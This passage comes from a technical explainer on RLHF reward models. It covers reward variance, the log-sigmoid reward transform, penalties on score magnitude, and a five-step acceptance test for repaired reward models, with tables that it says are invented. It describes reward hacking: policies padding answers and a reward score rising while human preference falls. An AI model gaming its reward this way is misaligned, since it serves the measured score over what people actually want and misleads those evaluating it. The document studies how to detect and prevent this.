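| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

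With the penalty, accuracy rose on hard pairs and fell on easy ones, while overall accuracy stayed the same. This may still benefit RLHF, because two outputs from the same policy often differ subtly. The top row is another team's published checkpoint, so the three rows below it make a cleaner comparison.

A policy trained on the penalised reward model, with a penalty weight of 0.001, had a length-adjusted win rate of 9.02% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 8.41% for the plain model. Hong and colleagues call this a 7% gain, but that figure is relative, and the absolute difference of 0.6 percentage points could be chance. The gap in average response length, 1,337 with the penalised model and 2,180 with the plain one, is less likely to be chance.

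The log-sigmoid reward in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* limits the spread after the reward model is trained, by shrinking the gaps between outputs that score well above a reference response. Suppose people prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With a KL coefficient of 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about ten, compared with 1.01 for the transformed reward. According to the paper, a learned reward model probably can't reliably tell two such answers apart, so the tenfold shift would mostly reflect noise.

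The experiments used PPO, a small PaLM 2 policy and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For helpfulness, the reference was the estimated 85th percentile of the SFT model's scores on each prompt. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one at every distance from the starting policy, according to both a larger reward model and a PaLM 2 judge. It also produced fewer very low and very high scores. The policy relied less on formatting answers as lists or telling people to see a professional. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference, and using the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero made results worse.

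### Whether limiting spread conflicts with the need for variance

Mostly it doesn't, because the two concerns apply to different scores. The invented example below shows four outputs for one prompt at two stages of training, with each score given relative to the reference.

| Stage | Scores relative to the reference | Standard deviation, raw | Standard deviation, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −2, −1, 0, 1 | 1.12 | 0.69 |
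| Late | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.12 | 0.05 |

Early in training, the policy keeps most of its learning signal. Later, the transformation collapses rewards by design on prompts where every answer already beats a good reference. With GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation would scale that 0.05 back up and undo much of the effect.

Hong and colleagues are concerned with extreme scores across the whole dataset, which a reward model can avoid while still clearly separating a policy's outputs. Their accuracy figures don't show how far apart the model scored outputs for the same prompt, so the effect of their penalty on reward variance is unknown. A heavy enough penalty on squared scores would make all the scores nearly equal.

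Flattening the rewards for excellent answers discards useful signal if the reward model can rank those answers correctly, but leaving them spread out makes reward hacking more likely if it can't. A developer can decide between the two by measuring the reward model's accuracy on pairs of high-scoring outputs.

### When nearly equal scores are correct

Some outputs are equally good. Suppose a policy answers "What is the capital of New Zealand?" with "Wellington" half the time and "The capital of New Zealand is Wellington" the other half, and people like both equally. A reward gap of 0.02 in favour of the longer reply does little harm, because with a KL coefficient of 0.05, the best policy under that reward writes the longer reply about 60% of the time. If a repair raises the gap to 1, the longer reply becomes almost 500 million times as likely as the short one.

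When outputs are equal in quality, any gap between their scores must come from something else, and forcing the scores apart trains the policy on that other feature. Suppose the reward model learns to score "The capital of New Zealand is Wellington" above "Wellington". The longer answer does no harm here, but the policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it may also start padding replies where people want brevity.

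An even split among annotators can also hide strong preferences. If half of them want a formal letter and half want a casual one, the average preference is a tie, though hardly anyone thinks the letters are equally good. A wide gap between the two letters' scores would impose one group's taste on the other. The prompt needs more detail about who is asking, which a wider spread of scores can't supply.

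### An acceptance test

The test below compares the old reward model with the repaired one. It needs a few hundred human judgments and some short training runs.

1. **Compare variance on one scale.** Take 500 prompts and ten outputs per prompt from the policy that will be trained. Score them with both reward models, standardise each model's 5,000 scores as Razin and colleagues did, and average the variance within prompts. A repair can raise this figure just by bringing different prompts' average scores closer together, so also divide the raw within-prompt standard deviation by the model's median absolute margin on a fixed set of held-out pairs. Both figures should rise.
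2. **Measure accuracy on fresh on-policy pairs.** Sample new pairs of outputs for prompts that neither reward model trained on. Ask several people to pick the better output or call the pair equal. Collect about 400 pairs with a clear winner and 100 ties. Accuracy on the clear pairs should rise, and the tied pairs should stay closer together than the clear ones.
3. **Rescore the same outputs.** Put them in differently arranged batches, or ask a language-model judge a second time. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are an output's two standardised scores, the noise variance is

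$$\hat\tau^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{mean}\big[(r_1-r_2)^2\big]$$

   The half is there because both scores contain noise. This figure should be a small fraction of the reward variance.

4. **Run a short training trial.** Train from the same starting policy with each reward model, using the same prompts, KL coefficient and reward scale, and at least three random seeds. An independent evaluator then compares the new outputs with the starting policy's on unseen prompts.
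5. **Watch for a rising score with falling quality.** Repeat the evaluation at several checkpoints, and record the KL divergence and answer length each time. Reject the repair if its own score keeps climbing while the evaluator's verdict gets worse.

The evaluator must have separate training data as well as separate weights. In an experiment Lambert describes, researchers split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised a policy against one model and monitored it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. This method catches errors specific to one model, but it can miss a bias that the annotators share, such as a liking for long answers, because both halves contain it. Blind human comparisons are safer for the final decision.

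Suppose a developer tries two repairs. Repair A adds human comparisons between the current policy's outputs. Repair B keeps the old data and changes the loss to require larger margins. The numbers below are invented.

| Check | Old model | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance, standardised | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Within-prompt standard deviation ÷ held-out margin | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
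| Accuracy on 400 clear pairs | 58% | 69% | 56% |
| Median gap on tied pairs ÷ median gap on clear pairs | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Noise variance from rescoring | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Repair B looks better than repair A on variance and has equally low noise, but it is no more accurate than the old model and separates tied pairs almost as widely as clear ones. Rescoring couldn't reveal this because repair B makes the same error every time, giving longer answers higher scores. Repair A's 11-point gain is more than three times the standard error of the difference.

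The developer could reject repair B at this point. The training trial shows what would have happened if they had used it. Wins are the share of 500 unseen prompts on which human judges preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting policy's.

| Updates | Repair A: own score | Repair A: wins | Repair B: own score | Repair B: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.10 | 53% | +0.18 | 52% |
| 200 | +0.20 | 56% | +0.39 | 49% |
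| 300 | +0.28 | 58% | +0.57 | 44% |

With 500 comparisons, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so repair A's 58% is a clear improvement and repair B's 44% is a clear loss. Under repair B, the average answer grew from 180 words to 310. Someone watching only the training reward would have chosen repair B, because its reward rose twice as fast.

Repair A passes for this policy. After the full run, the policy will write different outputs, so the developer should repeat the variance check on them. Suppose the variance has fallen from 0.31 to 0.05. If people still clearly prefer some of the new outputs to others, the reward model needs new comparisons. If they now rate most pairs as equal, the low variance is correct and training on those prompts can stop.
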